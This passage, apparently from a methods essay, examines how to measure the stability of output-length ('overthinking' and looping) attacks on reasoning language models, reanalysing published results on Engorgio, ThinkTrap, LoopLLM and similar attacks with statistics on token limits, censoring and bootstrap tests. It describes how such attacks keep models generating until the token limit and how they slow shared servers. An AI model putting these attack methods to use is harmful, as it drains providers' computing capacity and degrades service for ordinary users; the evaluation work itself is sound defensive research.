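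| Uncertainty of an average over items | Bootstrap over items | 1 per item for average length, at least 2 for a measure of variation |

The standard deviation figures assume normally distributed outcomes, and the pooled figure also assumes that items vary equally. Skewed lengths require more runs. The percentile figures hold for any continuous distribution. You can learn little about an item's upper tail from three runs, because there is only a 27% chance that any of them exceeds the 90th percentile.

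The number of runs needed depends on the model and the temperature. Arthur calculated how many runs would bring the standard error of an item's average log length below a fixed threshold. The published figures imply that this threshold is about 0.1, or roughly 10% of the length. DeepSeek-R1 needed 5 runs, Qwen3-32B 9 and GPT-OSS-20B 18. When the temperature was raised to 2, DeepSeek-R1 still needed 5, but GPT-OSS-20B needed more than 268, and only 25 runs were available.

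The bootstrap estimates a different uncertainty, which comes from the choice of items. The evaluator randomly draws a new set of the same size from the original items, allowing repeats and keeping each item's runs together, and recalculates the average. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms a confidence interval. Liu and colleagues could have used the bootstrap to check whether the gap between their attacks and the competition problems might be due to chance. It would have worked poorly for the commercial models, because three problems can form only ten different sets. The bootstrap also can't make up for too few runs. With three runs per item, the interval describes the average three-run half-range, not the average that ten runs would give.

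An evaluator with a larger pool of runs can test whether fewer would have been enough. Arthur drew 500 random subsets of each size from the pool and recalculated the study's main result, a correlation between the models' reasoning lengths and people's response times. At the recommended temperatures, the correlation became stable at 8 runs for DeepSeek-R1, 18 for Qwen3-32B and 19 for GPT-OSS-20B. Arthur cautions that results from larger subsets also agree more closely because the subsets share more runs. If the same test were applied to an attack's output lengths, the pooled standard deviation would level off, while the mean half-range would keep rising as long as new runs could still produce new extremes.

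## Does dividing by the mean make attacks comparable?

Even when two attacks have the same number of runs, comparing their half-ranges can be misleading if one attack produces much longer outputs. A half-range of 2,000 tokens is 50% of a 4,000-token average but only 10% of a 20,000-token average. If each average is midway between the shortest and longest runs, the longest run is three times as long as the shortest in the first case (6,000 and 2,000 tokens) but only 22% longer in the second (22,000 and 18,000).

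Dividing by the mean can reverse a ranking. In the study by Liu and colleagues, all three attack settings varied more than the competition problems when measured in tokens, but less when measured as a percentage of the mean. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal for forecasts of how many tokens will be used by an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the forecasts missed by an average of 32,200 tokens on long-document tasks, which was 4.2% of the average use of 771,200. On knowledge questions they missed by an average of 8,000 tokens, which was 15.8% of the average use of 50,600.

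Both rankings are correct, but they have different uses. A provider that keeps spare capacity for unusually long runs needs the figure in tokens, while someone who wants to know whether one run gives a good idea of an attack's usual effect needs the percentage.

### Does spread grow in proportion to length?

Comparing percentages is fair only if spread grows in proportion to the mean, so that outputs five times as long also have five times the half-range, other things being equal. If spread grows more slowly, an attack gets a lower relative error bound just by producing longer outputs.

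The standard deviation of response length could plausibly grow with the square root of the mean length or in proportion to it. Suppose a response consists of steps whose lengths vary independently, with a mean of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. A response of 40 steps averages 4,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 316, or 7.9% of the mean. A response of 200 steps averages 20,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 707, or 3.5% of the mean. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the mean because long and short steps partly cancel. But if an early choice, such as how carefully to check the work, lengthens or shortens every step by the same percentage, these changes don't cancel and the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean.

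On ordinary prompts, dividing by the median output length removed much of the difference between settings, but not all of it. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, ran each prompt 16 times on two small models and measured how far the output lengths typically fell from that prompt's median. Across four kinds of task, this distance ranged from 16.1 to 42.9 tokens, a factor of 2.7. As a share of the median, it ranged from 11.5% to 18.2%, a factor of 1.6.

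Perez-Ramirez, Kostic and Boman (2025), in *CASTILLO*, ran prompts from seven collections ten times each on 13 open models. The standard deviation of response length averaged between 7% and 45% of the mean, depending on the model and the collection. They single out programming tasks for their high percentages. These tasks also tended to produce longer responses, for which the square-root pattern predicts lower percentages. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits the pattern better. A small model that had already learned to write long reasoning varied less in length, relative to its mean, than a base model of similar size. The two models also differ in training, so length may not be the cause.

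The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that spread grows more slowly than length. They also tested a set of short factual questions, and on nine of the ten models the relative error bound was lower for the competition problems, which had longer outputs. On DeepSeek-R1, outputs for the competition problems were on average 23 times as long (18,136 tokens against 791), but the half-range was only 17 times as large (3,110 against 178). This is weak evidence because the two sets differ in much more than length.

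Output length still matters for the main comparison, because outputs in the 128-token attack setting were 43% longer on average than those for the competition problems. If spread grew with the square root of length, the competition problems' bound of 17.9% would fall to 14.9% at the attack's length, close to the attack's 14.1%. If spread grew at the rate seen on DeepSeek-R1, the bound would fall only to 17.3%. The difference in length, rather than any real difference in stability, could therefore explain most of the gap or very little of it.

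An evaluator with results for individual items can check how spread grows with length by plotting the logarithm of each item's standard deviation against the logarithm of its mean. A slope of 1 means spread is proportional to length, and a slope of one-half means it is proportional to the square root of length.

### The coefficient of variation and the logarithmic scale

Statisticians usually divide the standard deviation by the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation. An item's half-range over three runs is close to its standard deviation, so its relative error bound is close to its coefficient of variation. However, the relative error bound still tends to grow with the number of runs. If output lengths are normally distributed, an item with a coefficient of variation of 20% has an expected relative error bound of about 17% over three runs and 31% over ten.

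The coefficient of variation can exceed 100%. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports an average of 109% for 1,000 prompts from real chat conversations, with 100 responses to each. This is far above the 7% to 45% that Perez-Ramirez and colleagues found with ten runs. The prompts and models differ, and ten runs will often miss the rare, very long outputs that raise the coefficient most.

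The relative error bound, by contrast, cannot exceed 150% with three runs or 500% with ten. It approaches this maximum when one run produces nearly all the tokens. Engorgio's 141% on MiniMax-M2 is therefore close to the maximum for three runs.

Another way to measure relative spread is to take the logarithm of each length before calculating the half-range. The result depends only on the ratio of the longest run to the shortest:

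half-range on the logarithmic scale = ½ × ln(maximum / minimum)

For the earlier invented item with runs of 4,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens, this gives 0.405, close to the item's relative error bound of 41.7%. In tokens, 0.405 means that every run was within a factor of 1.5 of 6,000. That range extends from 4,000 to 9,000, so it reflects the lopsided spread and includes all three runs, whereas 6,000 ±2,500 leaves out the longest one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also describes variation as a ratio. Over four runs of the same coding problem, an agent's most expensive run generally used twice as many tokens as its cheapest.

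The standard deviation of the logarithms, usually written σ, is close to the coefficient of variation when the spread is small. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the exact relationship is

coefficient of variation = √(exp(σ²) − 1)

The values of 0.20 and 0.42 that Arthur measured for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B would correspond to 20% and 44%.

Real output lengths often have a longer tail than this formula assumes. In *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions*, the log-normal distribution passed a test of fit for 60.3% of the prompts, while the log-t distribution, which allows more very long outputs, passed for 93.1%. A log-t distribution has an infinite mean unless a token limit cuts the outputs off, so the mean and anything divided by it depend on where the evaluator sets the limit. In the version the paper adopts, the logarithms of the lengths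 still have a finite standard deviation, which is a good reason to measure spread on the log scale.

The drawback is that the logarithmic scale does not reflect what the extra tokens cost a provider. The difference between 50 and 100 tokens counts as much as the difference between 10,000 and 20,000, though a provider would hardly notice 50 extra tokens.

### Two ways to average the percentages

The evaluator must also choose how to combine items. In the earlier three-item example, the ratio of the averages was 9.9% and the average of the items' own ratios was 20.0%. The first figure is also an average of the items' percentages, but it weights each item by its share of all the tokens:

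B = (m₁b₁ + m₂b₂ + … + mₙbₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where mᵢ is the item's mean length and bᵢ its own relative error bound.

The ratio of averages suits a provider because it compares typical variation with typical cost. The average of ratios better describes a typical item, but items with very short outputs can dominate it because a few tokens change their length by a large percentage.

The same choice arises when researchers combine target models, and it can change the ranking of attacks. In the published averages, the relative error bound is 100.5% for Engorgio and 35.8% for the ICL attack. Recalculated from the study's table with each model's percentage weighted equally, the bounds are 32% for Engorgio and 44% for ICL. The order reverses because Engorgio was very unstable on one model that produced most of the attack's tokens, while ICL was fairly unstable on many models.

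### How large is the gap between the attack and the mathematics problems?

The comparison between the 128-token attack setting and the competition problems also depends on the method. The first row below gives the study's own percentages, and the others are recalculated from its results for each model. The original method divides the average half-range by the average length, while equal weighting averages the models' percentages:

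| Calculation | Attack, 128-token setting | Competition problems | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, all ten models | 14.1% | 17.9% | 3.8 |
| Equal weighting, all ten models | 16.7% | 19.2% | 2.5 |
| Original method, without Nemotron-3-Nano | 17.2% | 19.7% | 2.5 |
| Equal weighting, without Nemotron-3-Nano | 18.4% | 20.2% | 1.8 |
| Original method, seven open models | 13.0% | 18.1% | 5.1 |
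| Original method, three commercial models | 16.8% | 16.8% | 0.0 |

Nemotron-3-Nano has a large effect because only its attack outputs averaged close to the token limit, which left them little room to vary. Its outputs were also the longest, so under the original method its bound of 1.1% counts 11 times as much as Kimi-K2's 26.3%. Without Nemotron-3-Nano, the attack still looks steadier than the competition problems, but the gap shrinks by about a third. Weighting all ten models equally shrinks the gap by a similar amount. With equal weighting, the other two attack settings are even closer to the competition problems' 19.2%, at 17.6% for 256 tokens and 18.1% for 512 tokens.

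On three of the ten models, the attack in the 128-token setting was relatively less stable than the competition problems:

| Model | Attack, 128-token setting | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 28.1% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 14.4% |

The commercial results are very uncertain because they rest on only three competition problems. Even if those problems varied equally and their output lengths were normally distributed, a mean half-range over three problems with three runs each would have a typical error of about 30%. GPT-5's 14.4% could easily have been 10% or 19%. The lack of a gap on the commercial models is therefore weak evidence that the attack is no steadier there. The gap on the full set is also weak evidence that the attack is steadier on that set.

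### Testing a difference in stability

The bootstrap over items used to compute a confidence interval for an average can also test such a gap. For one target model, the evaluator repeatedly resamples the 150 attack prompts and the 30 competition problems separately, each time subtracting one set's relative error bound from the other's. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items and in their runs. To test an average over several models, the evaluator keeps each item's runs on all the models together, because a prompt whose results vary widely on one model may do the same on others. When two attacks modify the same set of questions, the evaluator should draw the same questions for both in each resample, so that differences between questions largely cancel.

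*TIME* (2026) ran 77 scenarios ten times each, averaged each scenario's runs, and bootstrapped 95% confidence intervals for its overall averages from 10,000 resamples of the scenarios. The same procedure works for a relative error bound if the evaluator keeps each item's half-range as well as its mean.

Resampling the runs within an item is a different procedure, which *Think Fast* (2026) uses to estimate the noise in the smallest number of reasoning tokens among a question's correct attempts. It would not work well for a half-range over three runs, because a resample can leave out the longest or shortest run but cannot contain a more extreme one. On average, the resampled half-range is exactly two-thirds of the original, so the attack would look steadier than it was.

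The test needs the minimum, maximum and mean for every item on every model, or preferably the length of every run. Liu and colleagues say their code is available, but the paper's tables give only averages over items, so readers cannot run the test from them. For the commercial models, readers would also need results for more than three competition problems.

A bootstrap over items also treats the ten target models as fixed, so it doesn't test whether the attack would be steadier on other models. The published table allows a rough check of this. The attack had the smaller relative error bound on seven models and the larger one on three. If each set were equally likely to have the smaller bound on any given model, a split at least this uneven would occur 34% of the time.

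## Why do outputs near the token limit look so stable?

The lowest relative error bounds in the study by Liu and colleagues come from Nemotron-3-Nano, which had a limit of 32,768 tokens per run. In the 128-token attack setting, its outputs averaged 32,530 ±351 tokens, a relative error bound of 1.1%. In the 512-token setting, they averaged 32,230 ±517, or 1.6%.

Liu and colleagues attribute the stability to the attack. They suggest that successful prompts reliably steer the model into long reasoning, where "stochasticity has limited room to shorten the response". However, the limit would remove most of the variation in recorded length even if the attack did not make the model's output more consistent. A run that would have ended at 40,000 tokens and one that would have ended at a million are both recorded as 32,768.

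Most of these runs probably reached the limit. In the 128-token setting, Nemotron's reasoning averaged 32,506 tokens, which left an average of 24 tokens for the final answer, compared with 362 on the competition problems. The software seems to have cut off most of the attack runs before the model began to answer.

The variation in Nemotron's output lengths almost disappeared only when the average was within a few hundred tokens of the limit. On short factual questions, its outputs averaged 4,464 ±3,856 tokens, a relative error bound of 86%. In the 256-token attack setting, they averaged 28,537 tokens, with a half-range of 4,189, or 14.7%.

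### The largest half-range a limit allows

If the average is close to the limit, the half-range has to be small. Let C be the token limit, and call the difference between C and a run's length its shortfall. If an item has n runs and a mean length of mᵢ, its shortfalls add up to n(C − mᵢ). The longest run can't exceed C, so the gap between the longest and shortest runs is at most the shortfall of the shortest run, which in turn is at most the sum of all the shortfalls. Halving the gap gives

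hᵢ ≤ (n / 2) × (C − mᵢ)

and averaging over all items gives

H ≤ (n / 2) × (C − M)

where H is the mean half-range and M the mean length. With three runs, the mean half-range can be at most one and a half times the distance between the mean and the limit. The ceilings below are not in the paper. They come from applying this formula to its published averages, with a limit of 32,768 tokens:

| Model and prompts | Mean ± half-range | Ceiling on the half-range | Half-range as a share of the ceiling |
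|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 128-token setting | 32,530 ±351 | 357 | 98% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 512-token setting | 32,230 ±517 | 807 | 64% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, 256-token setting | 28,537 ±4,189 | 6,347 | 66% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, competition problems | 23,191 ±2,399 | 14,366 | 17% |
| MiniMax-M2, 256-token setting | 30,924 ±7,252 | 2,766 | 262% |
| MiniMax-M2, ICL attack | 31,498 ±5,828 | 1,905 | 306% |

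The ±351 is small relative to the average of 32,530, but it is close to 357, the largest value possible for three runs with that average. Any attack whose outputs average 99% of the limit will have a relative error bound of at most about 1.5% over three runs, whatever the model would have done without the limit. The maximum rises with the number of runs, and for ten runs with the same average it would be 1,190 tokens.

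The share of the ceiling also indicates whether early stops fell repeatedly on the same prompts, because an item reaches its own ceiling only if no more than one of its runs stops short. In the 128-token setting the share was 98%, so two runs of the same prompt rarely both stopped many tokens short. In the 512-token setting it was only 64%, so some prompts must have had two or all three runs stop well short. Those prompts were consistently weaker, which the half-range doesn't count as variation.

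The two MiniMax-M2 results are impossible under a limit of 32,768 tokens, so if the published averages are correct, that model must have had a higher limit. A half-range of 7,252 around a mean of 30,924 requires a limit of at least 35,759 tokens. Liu and colleagues give the 32,768 limit for open models that they ran with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, so they may have run MiniMax-M2 another way. The same check can be used on any published table, because it needs only the mean, the half-range, the limit and the number of runs.

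In the 256-token setting, MiniMax-M2's outputs were nearly as long as Nemotron's longest but apparently had more room before the token limit, and their relative error bound was 23.5%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways too, but it shows that very long outputs are not always stable.

### How wildly varying lengths can give a bound of 1.1%

A simple model shows how much variation a token limit can hide. Suppose a response has the same small chance p of ending after every token. Real responses don't behave quite like this, but the model is a good test case because its response lengths are so unpredictable. Without a limit, they average μ = 1/p tokens, and their standard deviation is almost exactly as large as their mean. The relative standard deviation is therefore about 100%, whether responses average a thousand tokens or a million.

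Now add a limit of C tokens. The limit-hit rate is very close to

q = exp(−C / μ)

The recorded lengths then average μ(1 − q), and the expected half-range over three runs is ¾ × μ(1 − q)². Dividing the second by the first gives

relative error bound = ¾ × (1 − q)

In this model, then, the relative error bound is simply three-quarters of the share of runs that end on their own. It measures how often runs avoid the limit. These are the results for a limit of 32,768 tokens and three runs per item:

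| Average length without a limit | Limit-hit rate | Average recorded length | Relative error bound | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8% | 9,622 | 72.2% | 90% |
| 32,768 | 36.8% | 20,713 | 47.4% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 72.1% | 27,941 | 21.0% | 33% |
| 500,000 | 93.7% | 31,717 | 4.8% | 15% |
| 2,245,000 | 98.6% | 32,530 | 1.1% | 7% |

The last row is set to match Nemotron's average in the 128-token setting. To match it, each token must have about a one in 2.2 million chance of ending the output, so about 98.5% of outputs hit the limit. The model then predicts a half-range of 354 tokens, and Liu and colleagues measured 351.

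Any pattern in which early stops are rare and fall on different prompts will give a value close to the ceiling of 357, so the close match is not evidence that Nemotron has a constant chance of stopping. But the measured result is also what one would expect from a model whose uncut lengths vary by as much as their average, so a relative error bound of 1.1% cannot rule out that much variation.

The estimate of 351 is also imprecise. In the model, only six or seven of the 450 runs would stop early. The mean half-range would have a typical error of about 45%, so another 450 runs could easily have given ±200 or ±500. The published average is consistent with even fewer early stops, since as few as four runs could account for all the missing tokens.

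The relative error bound and the relative standard deviation in the last row differ by a factor of more than six, although they are nearly equal for any single item with three runs. The gap arises when the evaluator combines items. For about 96% of the items, all three runs reach the limit, so the half-range is zero. The other 4% have an average half-range of about 8,250 tokens, which makes the plain average over all items 354 tokens.

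The table's pooled standard deviation squares the distances, which gives much more weight to the few runs that fall thousands of tokens short. If early stops became 100 times rarer, the mean half-range would shrink by a factor of about 100, but the pooled standard deviation would shrink only by a factor of about ten. Averaging the items' standard deviations without squaring them first would give about 1.25%, close to the half-range figure. An evaluator can therefore report 1.1% (mean half-range) or 7% (pooled standard deviation) for the same runs, both far below the 100% that the limit hides.

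### When the stability is real

Some attacks leave little for sampling to change. *LoopLLM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied outputs in which a model repeats the same short piece of text until it reaches the token limit. The paper measured the model's entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

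Entropy averaged 0.278 over the output for ordinary prompts, compared with 0.082 and 0.147 for the two versions of the paper's attack. Two older attacks, one of them Engorgio, stayed near the ordinary level at 0.263 and 0.285. If these values are in natural units and the model were always choosing between two tokens, 0.278 would correspond to a split of about 92% to 8%, and 0.082 to about 98.4% to 1.6%.

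The repetition also reinforces itself. Li and colleagues tracked the probabilities through a response and found that once the repeated tokens became the most likely, their probability rose almost steadily with each repetition until it levelled off. In the constant-stopping model, an unfinished response has the same chance of ending at token 30,000 as at token 30. But in a loop, the chance of ending may fall as the response goes on, so a run that has repeated itself a hundred times will probably continue.

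A model caught in a perfect loop reliably fails to stop, so the recorded output length is just the evaluator's token limit. Li and colleagues report that outputs from one small model, Llama3-1B, averaged 1,024 tokens under a limit of 1,024. Three runs per prompt would have given a half-range of less than one token, and a limit of 2,048 might have given the same half-range around an average twice as high.

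It is unclear whether anything like this happened on Nemotron. Liu and colleagues do not report entropy, and they designed their attack to produce reasoning that looks like real problem-solving instead of mechanical loops. Their judge model checked outputs from Qwen3-32B for circular reasoning and similar signs, and flagged only 1.3% of them in the 512-token setting. But it read only the first 2,000 tokens of each output, and a loop could easily begin later. Long outputs can also continue without strict repetition. In some of the endless outputs that Yan and colleagues describe, the model keeps rephrasing its closing remarks, and in others it makes up questions and then answers them. Sampling can change the words of such outputs without making them end any sooner.

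### What happens at other temperatures

If an attack's outputs are stable because sampling has little influence, changing the temperature should make little difference. Three studies have tried this, with mixed results. Li and colleagues tested the version of their attack with the lowest entropy on two models, under a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| Decoding | GLM4-9B: success rate | GLM4-9B: average length | Mistral-7B: success rate | Mistral-7B: average length |
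|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 68% | 818 | 52% | 763 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 82% | 897 | 68% | 834 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 84% | 913 | 74% | 883 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 61% | 698 | 41% | 647 |

The attack changed little between temperatures 0.2 and 0.6, which are common settings, but weakened considerably at 1.2, so the loops are stable only within a range of temperatures. Li and colleagues suggest that a high temperature spreads probability to tokens outside the loop. They attribute the poor result for greedy decoding to the start of the response, where some other token is often slightly more likely than the repeated ones and greedy decoding always picks it.

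Part of the difference between greedy decoding and sampling may come from how success is defined. The success rate is the share of items that succeed, and an item succeeds if more than 12.5% of its 16 runs, meaning at least three, reach the limit. A prompt that reaches the limit on 20% of its runs has a 65% chance of counting as a success, so the rule can turn an unreliable prompt into a success. Greedy decoding mostly repeats one response, so the rule doesn't raise its success rate in this way. The average lengths don't depend on the rule, and they also rose with moderate sampling, so the effect is probably not just an artefact of the rule.

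The attack also weakened in the temperature test by Yan and colleagues described earlier. On Llama-3-8B, the average output length fell from 2,048 tokens, exactly the limit, at low temperatures to 1,684 at temperature 1. Since 71% of the runs at temperature 1 still reached the limit, the rest must have averaged about 790 tokens. At low temperatures, the half-range would have been zero, and a reader could have wrongly concluded that the outputs had a fixed length. Qwen1.5-1.8B was much less sensitive to temperature, and the share of its runs that reached the limit fell only from 97% to 90%.

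In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with a different attack. Under a limit of 4,096 tokens, outputs became longer as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, 1 and 1.7. They attribute this to the end marker, which is usually a very likely token when a sentence is complete but becomes less dominant at higher temperatures.

This may also explain why the studies disagree, since a higher temperature shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones. The attack studied by Yan and colleagues works by making the end marker very unlikely, so a higher temperature raises the marker's probability. If the end marker is still the most likely token at the end of a sentence, a higher temperature lowers its probability. In either case, a half-range measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

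### Checking with the limit-hit rate and a higher limit

The simplest safeguard is to report the share of runs that reached the token limit beside every average. This requires no extra runs, because most serving software records whether a run ended with the end marker or at the limit. A reader who saw "32,530 ±351, with 98.5% of runs reaching the limit" would know that the ± figure describes only the few runs that ended on their own. Liu and colleagues don't give this rate for Nemotron, and readers can't calculate it from the averages.

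A high limit-hit rate still doesn't show what the outputs would have done next. To learn that, the evaluator has to raise the limit. The table compares three imaginary attacks that all reach a limit of 32,768 tokens on 98.55% of their runs. In one, the chance of stopping is constant. In another, those 98.55% of runs are in loops that never end. In the last, uncut lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 45,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 5,600. The figures show the result of doubling the limit to 65,536:

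| Behaviour without a limit | Limit-hit rate at 65,536 | Average recorded length | Relative error bound, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of stopping | 97.1% | 64,589 | 2.2% |
| Endless loops | 98.6% | 64,823 | 1.6% |
| Bell curve around 45,000 | almost 0% | 45,000 | 10.5% |

Only the attack with the bell curve has a predictable output length, yet it now has by far the largest relative error bound. Ranking the three attacks by that bound would make it look the least predictable. The limit-hit rate readily distinguishes it from the other two.

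The other two, a constant chance of stopping and endless loops, are harder to tell apart by their averages, but counting the runs that end between the old limit and the new one separates them well. In 450 runs, endless loops would produce no such runs, while a constant chance of stopping would produce about six on average and none only about 0.2% of the time.

Li and colleagues tested their repetition attack on the same models under different limits, which allows this kind of test. On Llama3-8B, outputs averaged 981 tokens under a limit of 1,024 (96% of the limit) and 3,892 under 4,096 (95%). If the chance of stopping at each token had been constant, the second average should have been only about 3,460. The success rate also barely changed, from 93% to 94%. On Llama2-7B, it was 92% under limits of both 1,024 and 2,048.

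This is fairly good evidence of real loops, since most runs still going at 1,024 tokens must have continued for thousands more. It is not conclusive, because the search for an attack prompt stops once a prompt succeeds, and success depends on the limit, so the tests may have used different prompts. The longest limit in the study was 8,192 tokens, a quarter of the limit used for Nemotron.

Raising the limit costs money and has no effect beyond a certain point. Liu and colleagues describe the length of a response as the smallest of three numbers: the provider's limit, the space left in the model's context window (the maximum amount of text it can process at once), and the length at which the model would stop by itself. Evaluators can raise only the provider's limit.

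One set of runs at the highest feasible limit also covers the lower limits, because a model usually isn't told the limit. A run recorded under a limit of 65,536 tokens therefore also shows what a limit of 8,192 or 32,768 would have given.

### Treating cut-off runs as censored

When raising the limit further isn't practical, the evaluator knows only that a cut-off run would have been at least as long as the limit. Statisticians call such a value censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and their standard methods for handling it work equally well for output lengths.

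Discarding the cut-off runs and analysing only those that ended naturally makes an attack look weaker than it is, because it removes the longest outputs. In the constant-stopping model with a limit-hit rate of 98.5%, the remaining 1.5% of runs would average about 16,300 tokens, whereas responses would average over two million tokens if there were no limit. The remaining runs would have a relative standard deviation of about 58%, so the attack would seem quite unstable, whereas it would seem extremely stable if the evaluator kept the cut-off runs and took their lengths at face value.

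In one test, Liu and colleagues compared predicted output lengths with real ones. To save costs, they set a limit of 16,384 tokens and discarded every sample that reached it. The correlation was 0.75 on the model used to develop the predictor and 0.56 on another model. These figures exclude the longest outputs, which matter most for this kind of attack. The exclusion may not have inflated the correlations, because cutting off the top of a range usually lowers them. But the remaining samples can't show how well the predictor ranks the strongest prompts.

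A better approach is the Kaplan–Meier curve, named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who published it in 1958. It estimates the share of runs that are still going at each length, using every run for as long as it was observed. Suppose an evaluator runs one item five times with a limit of 10,000 tokens and then five more times with a limit of 20,000. A plus sign marks a run that the limit cut off:

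- Limit 10,000: 4,000; 7,000; 10,000+; 10,000+; 10,000+
- Limit 20,000: 6,000; 12,000; 16,000; 20,000+; 20,000+

Each time a run ends naturally, the evaluator multiplies the current estimate by the share of observed runs that continue past that length:

| Length at which a run ends | Runs still observed just before | Calculation | Estimated share still going |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
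| 6,000 | 9 | 90% × 8/9 | 80% |
| 7,000 | 8 | 80% × 7/8 | 70% |
| 12,000 | 4 | 70% × 3/4 | 52.5% |
| 16,000 | 3 | 52.5% × 2/3 | 35% |

The number of observed runs drops from seven to four at 10,000 tokens because three runs reach their limit there. These three stop contributing to the estimated share after that point, but they don't lower it, since none of them ended naturally. The share first falls below one-half at 16,000 tokens, which is the estimated median. Treating the recorded lengths as natural lengths gives a median of only 10,000.

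The curve doesn't give the average uncut length, because 35% of the runs are still going when it ends. The evaluator can instead calculate a restricted mean, which is the average length up to a stated point. It equals the area under the curve up to that point. Here the area up to 20,000 tokens is

4,000 × 100% + 2,000 × 90% + 1,000 × 80% + 5,000 × 70% + 4,000 × 52.5% + 4,000 × 35% = 13,600

So the same ten runs can give three different averages:

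| Treatment of the cut-off runs | Average length |
|---|---|
| Discard them | 9,000 |
| Count them as if they had ended at their limits | 11,500 |
| Restricted mean up to 20,000 tokens | 13,600 |

The restricted mean estimates what all ten runs would have averaged under a limit of 20,000. The other two averages depend on how many runs had the lower limit.

The method requires that the reason for cutting off a run be unrelated to how much longer the run would have continued. Limits that the evaluator sets in advance meet this condition. A service that stops responses that seem to be looping violates it, because it cuts off the runs that would have gone on longest. When the evaluator combines runs from many items into one curve, a bootstrap over items can give the curve's confidence interval.

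If every run has the same limit, the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of runs still going at each length, and the restricted mean up to the limit is the ordinary average of the recorded lengths. Nemotron's 32,530 tokens is therefore a valid restricted mean, provided it is labelled "up to 32,768 tokens". However, no calculation can recover from those runs how much the lengths would vary without the limit. With 98.5% of runs cut off, the data would cover only the shortest 1.5% of the distribution, and the median could be reported only as "more than 32,768".

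*ThinkTrap*, by Li and colleagues, plots the share of outputs below each length, a kind of plot in which cut-off runs appear as a sudden jump at the token limit. It also reports that outputs from the model attacked directly didn't always reach 4,096 tokens, because decoding is random. The average alone would have hidden this. When an attack succeeds on nearly every run, its success rate also looks stable because it has little room to vary.

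### When the capped figure is the right one

A provider that enforces a limit of 32,768 tokens never pays for output beyond it. The recorded length and its half-range are therefore the right measures of what an attack would cost that provider. In that case, the stability on Nemotron is real and useful, because the provider can expect nearly every such prompt to cost the maximum. The result doesn't carry over to a provider with a different limit.

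Liu and colleagues simulated how much the limit matters. They mixed ordinary short questions with prompts from their 256-token setting on a server with eight graphics processors that handled one request at a time. These are the results when attack prompts made up 10% of the requests:

| Token limit | Attack's share of computing time | Fall in ordinary requests processed per minute |
|---|---|---|
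| 4,096 | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,192 | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,384 | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,768 | 64.3% | 49.8% |

Each row is correct for a provider with that limit. Doubling the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 raised the attack's share of computing time by nearly 16 percentage points, while doubling it from 16,384 to 32,768 raised it by only seven, probably because many attack outputs ended on their own before the highest limit. The simulation used only ten attack prompts, so the exact percentages could easily change with different prompts.

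Lower limits also cut off long answers that ordinary users want. In *ThinkTrap*, Li and colleagues sent ten attack prompts a minute to a small server with four older graphics processors. Response speed stayed stable only with a limit of 128 tokens, which they considered far too short for normal use. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed down almost as much as it did without a strict limit. At that limit, outputs that would otherwise have reached 2,000 and 30,000 tokens would both have been recorded as 1,024, and the server would still have been overloaded.

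Capped output length is the wrong measure for comparing how strongly two attacks affect a model. If both attacks produce outputs that reach the limit on every run, they have the same average length and a half-range of zero, even if one attack's outputs would have stopped 100 tokens later and the other's would never have stopped.

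## How does the measure apply to attacks that either succeed or fail?

For most attacks, the outcome is a judge's label of success or failure rather than a length. An evaluator can still calculate a half-range by recording each success as 1 and each failure as 0. However, the half-range adds little information beyond the success rate, and dividing it by the mean makes it misleading.

### The half-range of a yes-or-no outcome

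With three runs, an item's half-range has only two possible values. It is 0 if all three runs have the same label and 0.5 if the labels are mixed. Let p be the per-item success probability, the chance that one run of the item succeeds. All three runs succeed with probability p³ and all three fail with probability (1 − p)³, so the labels are mixed with probability 3p(1 − p). The expected half-range is half of that:

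expected half-range = 1.5 × p(1 − p)

Dividing by the mean outcome, which is p, gives

relative error bound = 1.5 × (1 − p)

| Success probability | Expected half-range | Relative error bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.071 | 142.5% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.071 | 7.5% |

A prompt that succeeds on 5% of its runs is as predictable as one that succeeds on 95%, because 19 runs in 20 have the same outcome in both cases. Their half-ranges are equal, but their relative error bounds differ by a factor of 19. If the evaluator recorded refusals as 1 and successes as 0, the two percentages would swap.

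When every item has the same p, the bound gives no information beyond the success rate, because a reader can calculate either one from the other. For example, a bound of 7.5% corresponds to a success rate of 95%.

When items differ, the mean half-range also depends on how much they differ. If P is the average success probability and V is its variance across items, the expected value over three runs is

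1.5 × [P(1 − P) − V]

Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all runs, with three runs per item. The mean half-range is 0.375 if every item has a 50% chance of success, and zero if half the items always succeed and the other half never do. The measure distinguishes these cases, but with three runs it equals half the share of items with mixed labels. That share is easier to understand, so evaluators may as well report it directly.

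### How often the verdict changes

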